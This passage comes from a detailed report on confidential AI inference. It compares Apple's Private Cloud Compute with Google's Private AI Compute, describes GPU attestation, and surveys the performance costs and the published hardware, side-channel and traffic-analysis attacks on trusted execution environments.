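where $L$ measures how wrong the model's answer was. Dividing the weight's gradient by the bias's gradient gives the input back. If two pixels have the values 0.2 and 0.9 and $\delta$ is 0.5, the program stores 0.1, 0.45 and 0.5, and anyone can divide the first two numbers by the last to recover the pixels. Husain and Nguyen reconstructed the 64 × 64 version that the model had trained on almost perfectly. The gradient took up about 48 kilobytes, which is also what a colour picture of that size needs at four bytes per number, so the program had in effect saved a copy.

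The experiment isn't evidence that Apple keeps anyone's photos. It ran on a simplified imitation of PCC's checks, and the researchers had approved both programs themselves, so the outcome was largely predictable. On a real node, the program would also have needed a way to send the gradient out or preserve it through a reboot. But the identical outputs confirm that nobody can tell from a service's answers whether it keeps user data, so someone has to inspect the program itself.

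### An early critique

In June 2024, within days of Apple's announcement, Trail of Bits published a review of PCC based entirely on Apple's description. The firm praised the design but questioned how much outsiders could check, since that depended on what Apple released and Apple is "notoriously secretive". To judge the limits on logging, for example, researchers would need to know exactly which fields a node could send out. Trail of Bits also expected Apple's custom AI hardware to be difficult or impossible to reverse-engineer, and asked whether Apple would ever use PCC to train models.

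Apple addressed part of this four months later, when it released the research environment and the log filter's source code. Researchers have since used Apple's code and software to find flaws, including the token problems and the startup flaw.

Trail of Bits' objection about who owns the attestation keys still applies to the nodes with Apple's own chips. Apple says that in Google's data centres, attestation for the components most able to leak users' data depends on at least two roots of trust from independent companies, so one company's keys shouldn't be enough to fake it.

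Apple has promised to use prompts only to answer them. Outsiders can check this better than they could in the week of the announcement, because researchers can now look for training code in the published software images. The check is still incomplete, because Apple's research tools don't let researchers examine the production model, and they see each image only after a delay.

### A harmful update with a valid signature

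Every PCC release needs Apple's approval, including those for Google's data centres, where Google can't install its own version. No outside party has to agree, so Apple could approve a release that keeps prompts. An employee might get one past the company's reviewers without their noticing, or a government might order one.

In 2016 a US court ordered Apple to write software so that the FBI could get into a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way in. In May 2026 MacRumors reported Apple's warning that a Canadian bill, C-22, could force companies to build backdoors into encryption.

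A government would find it harder to target one person with modified PCC software than with modified software for that person's phone. Phones send requests only to nodes running logged releases, and Apple isn't supposed to know which node will receive a given person's request. A harmful release would therefore have to run on a large part of the system, and it would leave a permanent entry in the log.

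Non-targetability wouldn't help much once malicious software was running on every node. The software could read every prompt, search for a name or an email address, and keep only the matching requests. This would also keep the amount of stolen data small and make the theft harder to spot.

Suppose Apple logs and installs such a release on 1 March. The new hash appears in the log that day but looks like any other. If Apple meets its 90-day deadline, ten unpublished releases in a row mean at least ten new releases in about three months, so one more wouldn't attract attention. Apple has until 30 May to publish the software. Researchers can then compare it with the previous release, which might take days or months. If someone finds the backdoor in mid-June, mistakes it for an ordinary bug and reports it through the bounty programme, they can't disclose it until Apple fixes it. Apple says it resolves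 most reports within 90 days, so the public might not find out until September. By then the release could have been collecting prompts for over six months.

Finding a flaw might also take much longer. Apple's own reviewers missed the empty validation function that contributed to the startup flaw. That was apparently an honest mistake, but someone planting a backdoor would try to disguise it as one. Few people can find such flaws in a binary without symbols, and nobody outside Apple has a duty to examine each release.

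A secret government order might also bar Apple from publishing the image at all. A release that still has no files after 90 days should then make researchers suspicious, provided someone is tracking the dates.

The log probably wouldn't protect the first people whose prompts a harmful release collected. It works mainly as a deterrent. Apple has a lot to lose if researchers find a backdoor it signed, and the evidence would be permanent. This should discourage long-running surveillance, where the chance of discovery grows with every release. It would do less to stop someone who needed only a few weeks of prompts and didn't mind public discovery later.

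Apple could give outsiders time to inspect each release before it handles prompts by having phones refuse any release that hadn't been public for, say, two weeks. This would delay urgent security fixes, and publishing those fixes before they are deployed could expose holes that iPhones share. A less drastic option would be to show each release to outside reviewers under a confidentiality agreement before it handles any prompts. Apple did something somewhat similar in 2024, when it gave auditors and selected researchers early access to its research tools.

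### The audit of how servers join PCC

Outsiders can't check how Apple handles the machines by inspecting the published software. If an employee could obtain a PCC certificate for a server with a modified chip, phones would trust that server, and reading the code wouldn't reveal the problem.

Ernst & Young examines this part for Apple. Apple calls it the "Provisioning System", meaning the processes for setting up compute nodes, checking them afterwards and protecting the information in them. Apple publishes the results every quarter in a SOC 3 report, a standard format that gives an auditor's opinion of a company's internal controls without the details of the tests. Each report covers the previous 12 months, and the four that Apple had listed by July 2026 together cover the period from the summer of 2024 to the end of April 2026.

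The auditors apply criteria for security, processing integrity and confidentiality, and give "reasonable assurance" that Apple's controls worked. Their assurance is some evidence that Apple inspects servers before certifying them, which outsiders can't otherwise confirm. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) distinguishes between reviews by the company itself, by a third party and by the wider community. The community can review PCC's software, but users have to rely on Apple and the people it hires to check the hardware.

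Apple states that its auditor, Ernst & Young, expresses no opinion about Apple's AI services, so a clean report doesn't mean that Ernst & Young confirmed that nodes delete prompts. All four audit reports also cover periods that ended before Apple announced in June 2026 that PCC would run in Google's data centres. Apple says it keeps an append-only ledger of every machine there.

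## Extending the protection to GPUs, TPUs and rented data centres

Google's data centres also use different servers from Apple's. On Apple's chips, the processor, the graphics cores and the Secure Enclave sit on one piece of silicon. Most AI companies use servers in which an ordinary processor (CPU) sends the model's arithmetic to several accelerators, which are separate chips with their own memory. Many of these are Nvidia GPUs, but Google also designs its own accelerators, called tensor processing units (TPUs).

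A confidential virtual machine on its own protects only the CPU and its attached memory. If it sent a prompt to an ordinary GPU, the operator could read the prompt in transit or on the GPU. The attested boundary therefore has to cover every accelerator that handles the prompt and every connection between them.

### One model on several chips

A model with 400 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 400 gigabytes. An Nvidia B200 has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so the model needs at least three B200s, and probably more because the KV cache also takes up memory.

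Engineers often split each layer of the model among the GPUs, a method called tensor parallelism. Suppose one small part of a layer multiplies the inputs 3 and 5 by the weights 2 and 4 and adds the results:

$$3 \times 2 + 5 \times 4 = 26.$$

If one GPU holds the first weight and another holds the second, the first GPU gets 6 and the second gets 20. They must exchange these results to get the answer. GPUs that split a real model exchange thousands of numbers at every layer for every token. These numbers depend on the prompt, so someone who recorded them could probably work out much of the text.

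### How a virtual machine sets up a protected link to a GPU

Nvidia introduced confidential computing on the H100 but has published few details of how it works. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced the design together by intercepting messages between Nvidia's software and the chip, and comparing them with Nvidia's patents. They used a server with AMD CPUs and H100s, and connected one GPU to a confidential virtual machine. The main steps are:

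1. A small security processor on the GPU starts first. It checks Nvidia's signatures on the rest of the GPU's firmware before running it.
2. The GPU's driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, negotiates a shared secret with the GPU. They use SPDM, a standard protocol that lets the parts of a computer authenticate one another.
3. The driver and the GPU derive separate encryption keys from this secret for the different kinds of traffic, such as commands and data.
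4. The GPU produces an attestation report. It signs the report with a key that traces back to a unique identity key, which Nvidia burns into each chip during manufacture.

The virtual machine can then send the prompt to the GPU. The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory, so the driver encrypts the data and puts it in a shared area outside that memory. The GPU copies it over PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and other devices, and decrypts it. The operator can intercept the traffic but gets only encrypted data.

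The user needs evidence about both the CPU and the GPU. Intel's or AMD's report covers the virtual machine, and Nvidia's covers the GPU. But two genuine reports don't show that the chips are working together, because an attacker could take the GPU report from another server. To address this, *OpenPcc* (2026), a design for a PCC-like service on hardware that anyone can buy, combines the evidence into one signed token. The token also contains the server's public key, so a phone that encrypts a prompt with that key can link the key to both chips.

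Gu and colleagues explain that code and data have to be unencrypted in the GPU's memory while the GPU is processing them. (*OpenPcc* describes this memory as encrypted, which seems to be wrong for the H100.) The memory is protected instead by being in the same sealed package as the processor, but Nvidia doesn't claim to stop an attacker who opens the package and probes the connections inside.

The protection also depends on the virtual machine, which has full rights to configure the GPU. An attacker who takes over the virtual machine also gains control of the GPU.

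Much of Nvidia's firmware is secret. Gu and colleagues couldn't establish which of two processors on the GPU produces the attestation, because Nvidia's engineers named one in a talk and the company's patents name the other. They think this makes no difference to security, since users have to trust both processors anyway. But the uncertainty shows how little outsiders can check about a component that handles every prompt in readable form.

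Gu and colleagues could test only one GPU at a time because their platform didn't support confidential computing across several. Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs, including the B200, also encrypt traffic over NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, so a server can split a large model among eight chips without exposing the data they exchange.

### Apple's software on Google's machines

Apple announced PCC on Google Cloud on 8 June 2026. It handles the most demanding requests, such as those that need complex reasoning or an agent that uses tools. It runs Apple's own models, which were built with technology from Google's Gemini models. Apple is keeping its original PCC servers.

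The new servers use Nvidia Blackwell GPUs and Intel CPUs, which run confidential virtual machines with a technology called TDX. Google's Titan chip checks that the server starts with the right firmware. According to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), Apple and Google also wrote an open-source version of the host software, which runs underneath the virtual machines.

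Most confidential computing systems rely on memory encryption to stop the host software from reading protected data. Apple considers this insufficient, partly because a malicious host might still learn information from side channels, such as the pattern of memory accesses. It therefore includes the host software in the trusted computing base and applies the same rules to it as to the rest of PCC, including public inspection and no special access for engineers. To spy through the host, a Google engineer would have to replace attested software and then get past Intel's encryption. The drawback is that researchers have more code to inspect.

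Apple describes three other protections against Google's staff, suppliers and outside attackers.

The first is the use of at least two independent roots of trust for the components most able to leak users' data. If an attacker steals an Intel signing key and uses it to vouch for a fake virtual machine, the phone should still reject the server, because the attacker can't produce the matching evidence from the second company. Apple hasn't said in its announcement which pairs of companies vouch for which components. The arrangement helps less if one attack on a server defeats both chips.

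The second protection is a ledger that lists every Google Cloud machine in PCC. Because a machine also has to be on this ledger, an attacker can't just use a genuine chip bought elsewhere, which WhatsApp's app originally allowed. The ledger can't show whether anyone has opened a listed machine since it was installed.

Apple also keeps each server's attested keys in a separate confidential virtual machine, which receives no input from outside. As on Apple's own servers, a separate process reads each request first, and Apple frequently restarts the shared inference software. An attacker who takes over that software can't copy the private key and use it later to decrypt other people's requests.

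At a conference later in June, Apple's head of security engineering, Ivan Krstić, presented a scale for ranking cloud AI systems. Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) reports that the scale runs from level 0, where users have only a company's promises, to level 3, which requires defences against side channels and hardware tampering. Level 3 closely matches what Apple says it has built with Google. Apple can be expected to do well on its own scale, but the distinctions are useful because many products described as "confidential" would reach only level 1.

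### What Apple has released since June

In June, Apple announced a preview of the system and said it would gradually reach its full protections over the summer. InfoQ (2026) still described it as a preview in July. Apple doesn't appear to have said since then that the full protections are in place. The next post on its security research blog after the June announcement, published on 15 September, was about Apple Reference Image, the feature for certifying photos.

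Apple also promised to update the PCC Security Guide later in the year. The guide grew in July, but none of the 45 new lines that ConductAtlas recorded in the guide's table of contents mentions Google Cloud, Nvidia or TDX. Some general chapters may apply to the new servers, but the July expansion probably wasn't the promised update.

Until Apple publishes that update, outsiders know the design mainly from a short announcement and a conference talk, so researchers can't judge, for example, whether the two roots of trust are independent. More problems in the underlying hardware are also likely. Google Cloud disclosed a vulnerability in Intel's TDX firmware on 11 August. It isn't known to have affected PCC, but it illustrates why Apple wouldn't want to depend on Intel alone.

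### Google's Private AI Compute

Google had launched its own system, Private AI Compute, seven months earlier for features on its Pixel phones. These include Magic Cue, which makes suggestions based on what the user is doing, and summaries in the Recorder app (Yagnik, 2025, *Private AI Compute*). Yagnik, a Google vice president, says no one but the user can access the data, "not even Google".

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), a technical brief, describes two kinds of protected machine. Servers that receive and route requests run in confidential virtual machines on AMD processors. The model runs on TPUs, which Google has "hardened", for example by removing shell access. Google says this gives privacy and security comparable to those of a typical TEE. Another protected server checks each reply against Google's policies, and for copyrighted material, before the phone receives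 it.

The phone doesn't judge the servers in the way an iPhone does. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, NCC Group's review of the system, explain the chain of trust:

1. The phone encrypts its data so that only someone with a particular private key can read it.
2. Keystore, a service inside Google, holds that key. It will use the key only for a server that presents a valid authorisation token.
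3. Borg Prime, the system that manages computing tasks across Google's network, issues the token after checking the server's attestation.

Google's own systems check whether its servers are genuine. Anderson and colleagues describe how Google could abuse this by having Borg Prime issue a token to an altered server that sends a copy of every prompt elsewhere. The phone would still accept the connection.

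They conclude that a rogue administrator would find it very hard to access users' data, but that Google could still expose it if it decided to do so "as a whole organization". This contradicts a literal reading of "not even Google". They consider this risk unavoidable because Google designs the TPUs and could always build in a way to extract data.

That is true of the chips, but it doesn't explain the rest of the design. PCC already published its software images and had phones check attestations themselves, so Google could have given outsiders a better chance of noticing a modified server. Anderson and colleagues say they know of no commercially reasonable protection that Google left out, which seems generous to Google.

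### What NCC Group found

Google hired ten consultants, who spent 100 person-days on the review in 2025, including 15 on the public report. Google excluded the AMD platform and the phone apps from the review. The consultants reported 11 findings, of which three were medium risk, four were low risk and four were informational. Two of the medium-risk findings would have let an attacker overload a program by sending it too much data. The third was the timing leak in the relay that hides users' internet addresses.

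As in PCC, Cloudflare and Fastly run the relay, and the phone gets blind-signed tokens from a separate Google server. That server can identify the device but never receives the prompt. The weakness is that the phone contacts this server each time the user sends a new prompt, and has to get one token while connecting, using a number that the inference system has just sent. Google therefore has a record of an identified phone requesting a token and another of an anonymous prompt arriving very soon afterwards.

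If only one person were using the service at that moment, Google could match the two immediately. With many users it is harder, but Google can narrow down the sender by comparing several requests from the same person. Suppose ten million phones use the service, and 10,000 of them ask for tokens in any window of a few seconds. If one person regularly sends unusually large documents, Google can guess that these requests have the same sender. The first request leaves 10,000 possible phones. Each of the others has a one in 1,000 chance of also asking for tokens in the second request's window, so about ten remain alongside the sender's. After the third request, the sender's phone is probably the only one left.

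Anderson and colleagues thought the leak was hard to exploit, but they called timing attacks the most prominent risk to users' privacy in the system because a single insider might be able to carry them out, probably without being noticed. Google replied that its many users create enough noise to hide individuals. This argument is reasonable for ordinary requests but weaker for people with distinctive habits. NCC Group understood that Google was working on a fix.

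PCC should resist this particular attack better, because Apple's devices keep a stock of tokens and needn't request new ones just before a prompt.

The consultants had to take a lot on trust in other parts of the review too. They couldn't access Google's crash reports directly, so Google's staff crashed three programs during a screen-share to show that the contents of memory weren't saved. The consultants found few obvious privacy problems among the more than 370 internal services that the system was allowed to contact, but there were so many that they could check each only briefly. Google also told them that a deliberately malicious program could ignore these limits on outgoing traffic.

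| | PCC | Private AI Compute at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Apple's chips; in Google's data centres, Intel CPUs, Nvidia GPUs and Google's Titan chip | AMD CPUs, Google's TPUs and Titan chip |
| Identity hiding | Outside relays, and blind-signed tokens that the phone collects in advance | Outside relays, and blind-signed tokens that the phone collects for each new prompt |
| Published software | Software images and some source code; Apple has promised the images for Google's data centres too | Hashes only |
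| Outside review | Any researcher can inspect the software and earn rewards; Ernst & Young audits how servers join | NCC Group, hired by Google; other auditors need access from Google |

At launch, Google said that later versions would let experts inspect the attestation evidence and more of the software, and that it would pay researchers for finding flaws in the system.

*OpenPcc* applies Trail of Bits' objection about PCC's attestation keys to Google as well as Apple. Its comparison table still gives Google full marks for separating the service from the root of trust, perhaps because of the AMD processors, but the objection clearly holds for Google's TPUs.

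### What the protection costs

Confidential computing slows a well-configured GPU by only a few per cent, but other setups lose much more speed. *Confidential LLM Inference* tested Meta's Llama 2 models on Intel CPUs and also measured the H100. Asad and Grunseid used a server with Intel CPUs and eight B200s, changing only whether the confidential features were on between runs. Figures in billions are numbers of weights.

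| Model and setup | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|
| Llama 2, one Intel CPU, TDX | 6–11% |
| Llama 2, two Intel CPUs, TDX | 12–24% |
| Qwen3 (8 billion), one B200, standard software | 34–39% |
| Qwen2.5 (72 billion), one B200, modified software | Median 1.2%, worst 6.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion), four B200s | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, eight B200s | 3–4% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, eight B200s, replies of 256 tokens | 14% |
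| Training models of about 40 billion, eight B200s | 10–13% |

The GPU does its arithmetic at almost full speed. Much of the delay comes from commands, because the CPU has to send each one through the encrypted link, which adds about 12 microseconds. In one test, a nine-billion-weight model answered eight requests at once. Every time it wrote one token for each request, the CPU sent about 185 commands:

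$$185 \times 12 = 2{,}220 \text{ microseconds}.$$

The estimated delay was about 2.2 milliseconds on a step that normally took 4.5, and the measured delay was almost the same. The server generated a third fewer tokens per second. Engineers can avoid most of this slowdown by recording the sequence of commands once and having the GPU replay it. In a simplified test, this cut the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

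Using several GPUs adds a second slowdown, because encryption reduces the speed of the links between them by roughly 10–18% and makes small messages take about four times as long. This matters most while the model reads the prompt, when the GPUs exchange a lot of data. A long reply spreads that delay over more tokens, which is why the performance loss with MiniMax-M2.7 was much larger for short replies. A large misuse classifier that reads a long conversation and answers with one word would also have the larger loss.

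Splitting the model differently can also help. When engineers divided the attention part of each layer between GPUs, the loss for MiniMax-M2.7 grew from 9% with prompts of 4,000 tokens to 14.5% with 32,000. For a Qwen model with 397 billion weights, which kept the attention calculations for each request on one GPU, the loss instead fell from 11% to 2%. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different models and numbers of GPUs, but encrypted traffic between GPUs may plausibly explain the difference.

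A service that needed 100 GPUs without protection would need about 103 if protection reduced throughput by 3%, and about 154 if it reduced throughput by 35%. Nvidia also disables its detailed performance-measuring tools in confidential mode because they could leak data, which makes it harder for engineers to work out why a server is slow.

Asad and Grunseid tested a single server. Eight B200s together have nearly 1,500 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model with a trillion weights at one byte each. But providers often spread one model's work over several servers. Asad and Grunseid expect protection to be harder in that setup, though they have not measured it.

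### Which companies hide frontier prompts, and from whom

Google runs Gemini models this way for some phone features, and Apple does the same with its own Gemini-based models. An ordinary conversation in Google's Gemini app doesn't necessarily get the same protection.

It is less certain whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft serve any of their strongest models confidentially as of December 2026. Gloria Z's count of services in production by June included none of them, though it may have been incomplete. ChatGPT's standard versions don't work like PCC, because OpenAI stores conversations in a form that it can search and hand over to a court. Microsoft sells TEE software through its cloud marketplace, but that doesn't show how it runs the models it offers.

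*OpenPcc* notes that Anthropic's 2025 design with Pattern Labs came without a deployable system, published programs or source code. An unpublished system could exist, but users couldn't check it. The design also doesn't by itself remove the need to trust the model's owner, so adopting it might hide prompts from Amazon or Google but not from Anthropic.

The same limit applies to most confidential machines for rent. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) describes Google Cloud's confidential GPU servers and free tools for encrypting a prompt from an app to the TEE. One customer, Vertebrae, uses the servers to process sensitive workplace discussions. The hardware prevents Google from reading those discussions, but Vertebrae chooses the software that processes them. Its users can be sure the software doesn't copy them only if someone they trust can inspect it.

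| Service | Can the host read prompts? | Can the company offering the model read them? |
|---|---|---|
| PCC on Google Cloud | No, by design | No, by design, unless Apple approves harmful software |
| Private AI Compute | Individual staff can't; Google as a whole could | The same company |
| An app on rented confidential GPUs | No | Depends on its software |
| Anthropic's published design | No | Users can't rule it out without an audit |
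| Standard ChatGPT | Technically yes | Yes |

Speed is no longer a convincing reason for frontier companies to avoid confidential inference, at least on a single well-configured server. But adopting it would mean giving up prompts as training data and losing their normal methods of finding people who misuse the model.

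## Attacks on the hardware and on encrypted traffic

Confidential inference depends on a processor protecting data from the company that owns the hardware. Intel and AMD designed their server TEEs mainly against hostile software. Their threat models include an attacker who controls the operating system and the hypervisor, but not one who opens the server's case. A cloud operator can control the software and also open the case, since its technicians replace faulty memory and its suppliers deliver the machines. A government might also order the operator to give someone else access to the machines.

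### What memory encryption leaves out

The processor encrypts a TEE's data before writing it to main memory, which in a server usually sits in modules that plug into the motherboard. In the physical attacks of 2025 and 2026, researchers put an interposer, a small circuit board, between a memory module and its slot to watch or disturb the traffic.

Interposers are useful to an attacker because memory encryption on current servers is deterministic, so the same value written to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. If the processor writes a 5 and the memory receives 83, an observer who sees 83 at that address again knows that the value is the same as before. If a program's secret key determines which entries it reads from a short table of known values, recognising those values can reveal the key.

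The processor also can't check whether encrypted data is up to date. If a program changes a setting from 1 to 0 and an attacker stops the change from reaching memory, the old 1 remains and still decrypts correctly.

Intel's earlier technology for personal computers had protections against both problems. It varied the encryption with every write, according to *TEE Anchor* (2026). But it could protect only 512 megabytes. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), Intel gave up these protections on servers to raise the limit to a terabyte. Intel can't restore them with a software update because the encryption engine is part of the processor.

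### Four physical attacks in a year

The attacks affected Intel's SGX, which protects a single program, as well as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. DDR4 and DDR5 are the older and newer kinds of server memory.

| Attack | Cost of equipment | Hardware affected | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | About $50 | DDR4 servers with SGX or SEV-SNP | The ability to read and change memory that SGX protects |
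| WireTap (September 2025) | Under $1,000 | DDR4 servers with SGX | A key for signing SGX attestations |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Under $1,000 | DDR5 servers with SGX, TDX or SEV-SNP | A key for signing SGX and TDX attestations, and signing keys from an AMD confidential virtual machine |
| DDRop (September 2026) | $159 | DDR5 servers with SGX, TDX or SEV-SNP | The memory of a TDX virtual machine, and forged TDX attestations |

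Before these attacks, defenders of TEEs could argue that physical attacks needed a specialist laboratory. Chuang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of $170,000 for such equipment, but built their own from second-hand parts using tweezers and a soldering iron. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, extracting a key takes under 45 minutes with WireTap and about 15 with TEE.fail.

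The Intel server in the TEE.fail experiment had every security update and Intel's highest trust rating. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the researchers also got past a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, because it doesn't hide the encrypted data on the wires between the processor and memory.

The board described in *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) is much easier to conceal than earlier DDR5 interposers, which were bulky and required slowing the memory down. It runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. An attacker who controls the host can then do everything else through software. In one demonstration, the host read a TDX virtual machine's memory and then restored the original state, so the victim kept running with an unchanged attestation. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the effect on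 AMD's SEV-SNP was more limited.

In response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel said it had described the limits of its memory encryption in 2021 and wouldn't assign the attacks CVE numbers, the usual identifiers for security flaws. Intel took the same position on the DDR5 attack in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD ruled out any mitigation in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's scope. Both companies also called DDRop out of scope.

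Intel suggested that a stronger integrity mode on its newer processors would help against attacks like Battering RAM. That mode should stop an attacker from tampering with another customer's virtual machine, but De Meulemeester and colleagues found that the attacker could still forge an attestation.

The chip makers disclosed the limitation, but many customers buy confidential computing because they don't want to trust the operator. After TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues advised users to make sure they trust their cloud, which means users still have to rely on the operator for protection against physical attacks.

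### Why a stolen key is worse than a stolen prompt

An attacker who reads a server's memory gets the prompts on that server while the attack lasts. Stealing the server's attestation key lets an attacker sign a statement that a different computer is a genuine, fully updated TEE running approved software, even if that computer has no protection and sits in the attacker's home.

Chuang and colleagues ran a web interface for a language model outside any TEE, and it still passed both Intel's and Nvidia's checks. They presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own, without extracting a key from an Nvidia GPU. The software that should have detected the substitution relied on the Intel attestation, which they could forge.

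The number of fake machines matters too. In the earlier illustration, with five nodes chosen from 1,000 for each request, one compromised node could read 0.5% of requests. If an attacker used stolen keys to make 100 of the 1,000 nodes fake, the share of requests that at least one fake node could read would be about

$$1 - 0.9^5 = 41\%.$$

Random selection therefore gives little protection if an attacker can add machines freely. The service also needs an inventory of its own hardware.

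A related problem affects the connection between the user and the server. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which WhatsApp's Private Processing uses. An attacker can divert a connection to a compromised machine, and the user's software will still accept it as the real one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack, because attestation identifies the software but not where the server is.

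Chuang and colleagues report that after TEE.fail, several blockchain projects began separately verifying that a TEE was in a known cloud or accepting only listed processors. Intel has designed a signed statement that lets an operator confirm it controls a particular processor, but the Ritual engineer's essay says the tools for it hadn't shipped. The essay also says that Google Cloud's ordinary TDX machines carried no such signature, so anyone could run Google's published firmware at home and get an attestation that looked the same.

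### Attacks by the host's own software

An administrator may be able to attack the system without installing an interposer in view of the server-room cameras. In 2026 researchers published several software attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP, the technology underlying Private Processing. All of them assume that the attacker controls the host, as the operator does.

StackWarp, an attack from the CISPA research centre in Germany, runs a program alongside the victim on the same processor core. The program disturbs the victim's calculations rather than reading the protected memory directly. The researchers recovered a private key from one faulty signature, and could also run their own code inside the confidential virtual machine. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports that AMD rated the flaw medium severity and had issued fixes for its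 main server processors in July and October 2025. That rating seems low for an attack that defeats the purpose of the product, though the attacker needs administrator rights on the host.

In April, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack that interferes with how an AMD processor sets up its memory protection at startup. The processor then reports that protection is on even though a crucial part of it is missing. *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* (Tom's Hardware) says the attack worked every time. The attack let the host read a virtual machine's memory or forge its attestation. AMD released firmware updates for three generations of processors. In September, *Mior* (2026) described another attack with the same results through the same part of the chip, which suggests that AMD's problem there was not limited to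 one mistake.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, broke the mechanism that is supposed to make such updates effective. Each AMD chip contains a secret root seed, from which it calculates a different secret for each firmware version. Somewhat simplified, the rule is

$$s_{v-1} = H(s_v), \qquad s_{255} = \text{root seed},$$

where $H$ is a hash function and $v$ is the version number. Firmware at version 10 receives a secret based on $s_{10}$. It can calculate $s_9$ by hashing once more, but it can't get $s_{11}$, because nobody can run the hash backwards.

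Shen and Qin extracted the root seed from EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP. Anyone who has the seed can calculate the secrets for every version, including those AMD hasn't released. The attack used a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 and needed no physical access.

A stolen root seed weakens the firmware check that Meta added to the WhatsApp app, because the versions in the attestation and the certificate would presumably match. Meta's list of its own chips would still exclude a Milan processor bought elsewhere.

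A side channel can also reveal a prompt without a forged attestation. Before a model processes a prompt, a program called a tokenizer divides the text into tokens and looks each one up in a table. The host can't read the encrypted table, but it can observe which memory locations the tokenizer accesses. If the host has learned which location belongs to which token, it can work out the text from the sequence of locations.

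*OTRO* (2026) describes TDXRay, an attack that reconstructed prompts from an unmodified virtual machine under Intel TDX. The reconstructions were more than 90% similar to the originals across several model families. AMD states in *TDXRay* that the techniques fall within side channels it already documents as out of scope. *OTRO* proposes a tokenizer that makes extra memory accesses to hide the real ones, so that its accesses look the same whatever the text.

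Parts of the system other than the tokenizer may also leak information. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) lists side channels in token-by-token generation among the unsolved problems of confidential computing for AI agents.

### What the size of a reply reveals

An internet provider, or anyone else who can observe the network traffic, can learn something about a conversation without access to the server. Chatbots usually send a reply in small pieces as the model writes it. Encryption hides the text of each piece but not its approximate length. If the encryption adds 100 bytes to every piece, pieces of three, nine and two characters become packets of 103, 109 and 102 bytes. The timing of the packets also depends partly on what the model is writing.

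In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Geoff McDonald and Jonathan Bar Or of Microsoft tested how much the sizes and timings of encrypted packets reveal about a conversation's topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering, and took 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora for comparison. They sent the questions to 28 language models from major providers, recorded this data, and trained classifiers to pick out the conversations about money laundering.

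For many of the models, the classifiers scored above 98% on a standard measure that combines the share of target conversations they find with the share of their flags that are correct. The researchers also considered a more realistic case, with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on the topic, and reported that for many models a snooper could find 5–20% of the target conversations with no false alarms.

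The claim about false alarms is weaker than it sounds, because a classifier that wrongly flags none of 11,716 unrelated questions could still, at the 95% confidence level, wrongly flag as many as one in 3,900. In a million conversations, of which 100 concern money laundering, that could mean about 250 wrong flags, compared with five to 20 correct ones. A government could still use such a list to decide whom to investigate further, which might be bad for the people on it whether or not they had asked about money laundering.

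McDonald and Bar Or tested adding random padding, sending several tokens together, and inserting fake packets. Each defence reduced the leak, but none eliminated it. OpenAI and Microsoft have since added random text of varying length to the pieces of a streamed reply, and Mistral and xAI have also deployed protections.

Running the model in a TEE makes no difference to this attack, because the packets leave the protected server with the same sizes and timings. In PCC, the outside relay receives both the user's internet address and the size of each message, so it would be a good place to attempt it. Nobody appears to have published a test of this attack on PCC.

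### The companies behind the root keys

Unlike the attackers considered so far, a chip maker might not need to steal a key, because it can certify new ones. For this reason, Gloria Z calls the origin of the keys the hardest part of TEEs to accept. A dishonest chip maker, or a government with power over one, could in principle make an ordinary computer pass as a TEE.

In an essay, Ritual's engineer suspects that Intel and AMD keep key material for every processor they sell, and worries that the US government could demand it with a national security letter, a type of secret order. The engineer admits that this is speculative, and the essay overstates the power of those letters, which cover records such as names and billing details. A demand for signing keys would need a different legal basis, but the concern doesn't depend on the exact kind of order. The government could compel a cloud company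 to supply the encrypted traffic and a chip maker to supply the keys.

Dionna Glaze, who worked on firmware transparency at Google before moving to Apple in 2025, takes a more modest view of confidential computing. The essay quotes Glaze as rejecting the idea that it can remove the host from the list of trusted parties, and describing its purpose as "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive". That seems a fair description of what current hardware can do.

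Requiring keys from several companies helps less against a government than against one dishonest chip maker, because Intel, AMD, Nvidia, Google and Apple are all American. Gloria Z argues that an international AI treaty probably couldn't rely only on chip makers from one country. People outside the United States who worry about American surveillance have the same problem.

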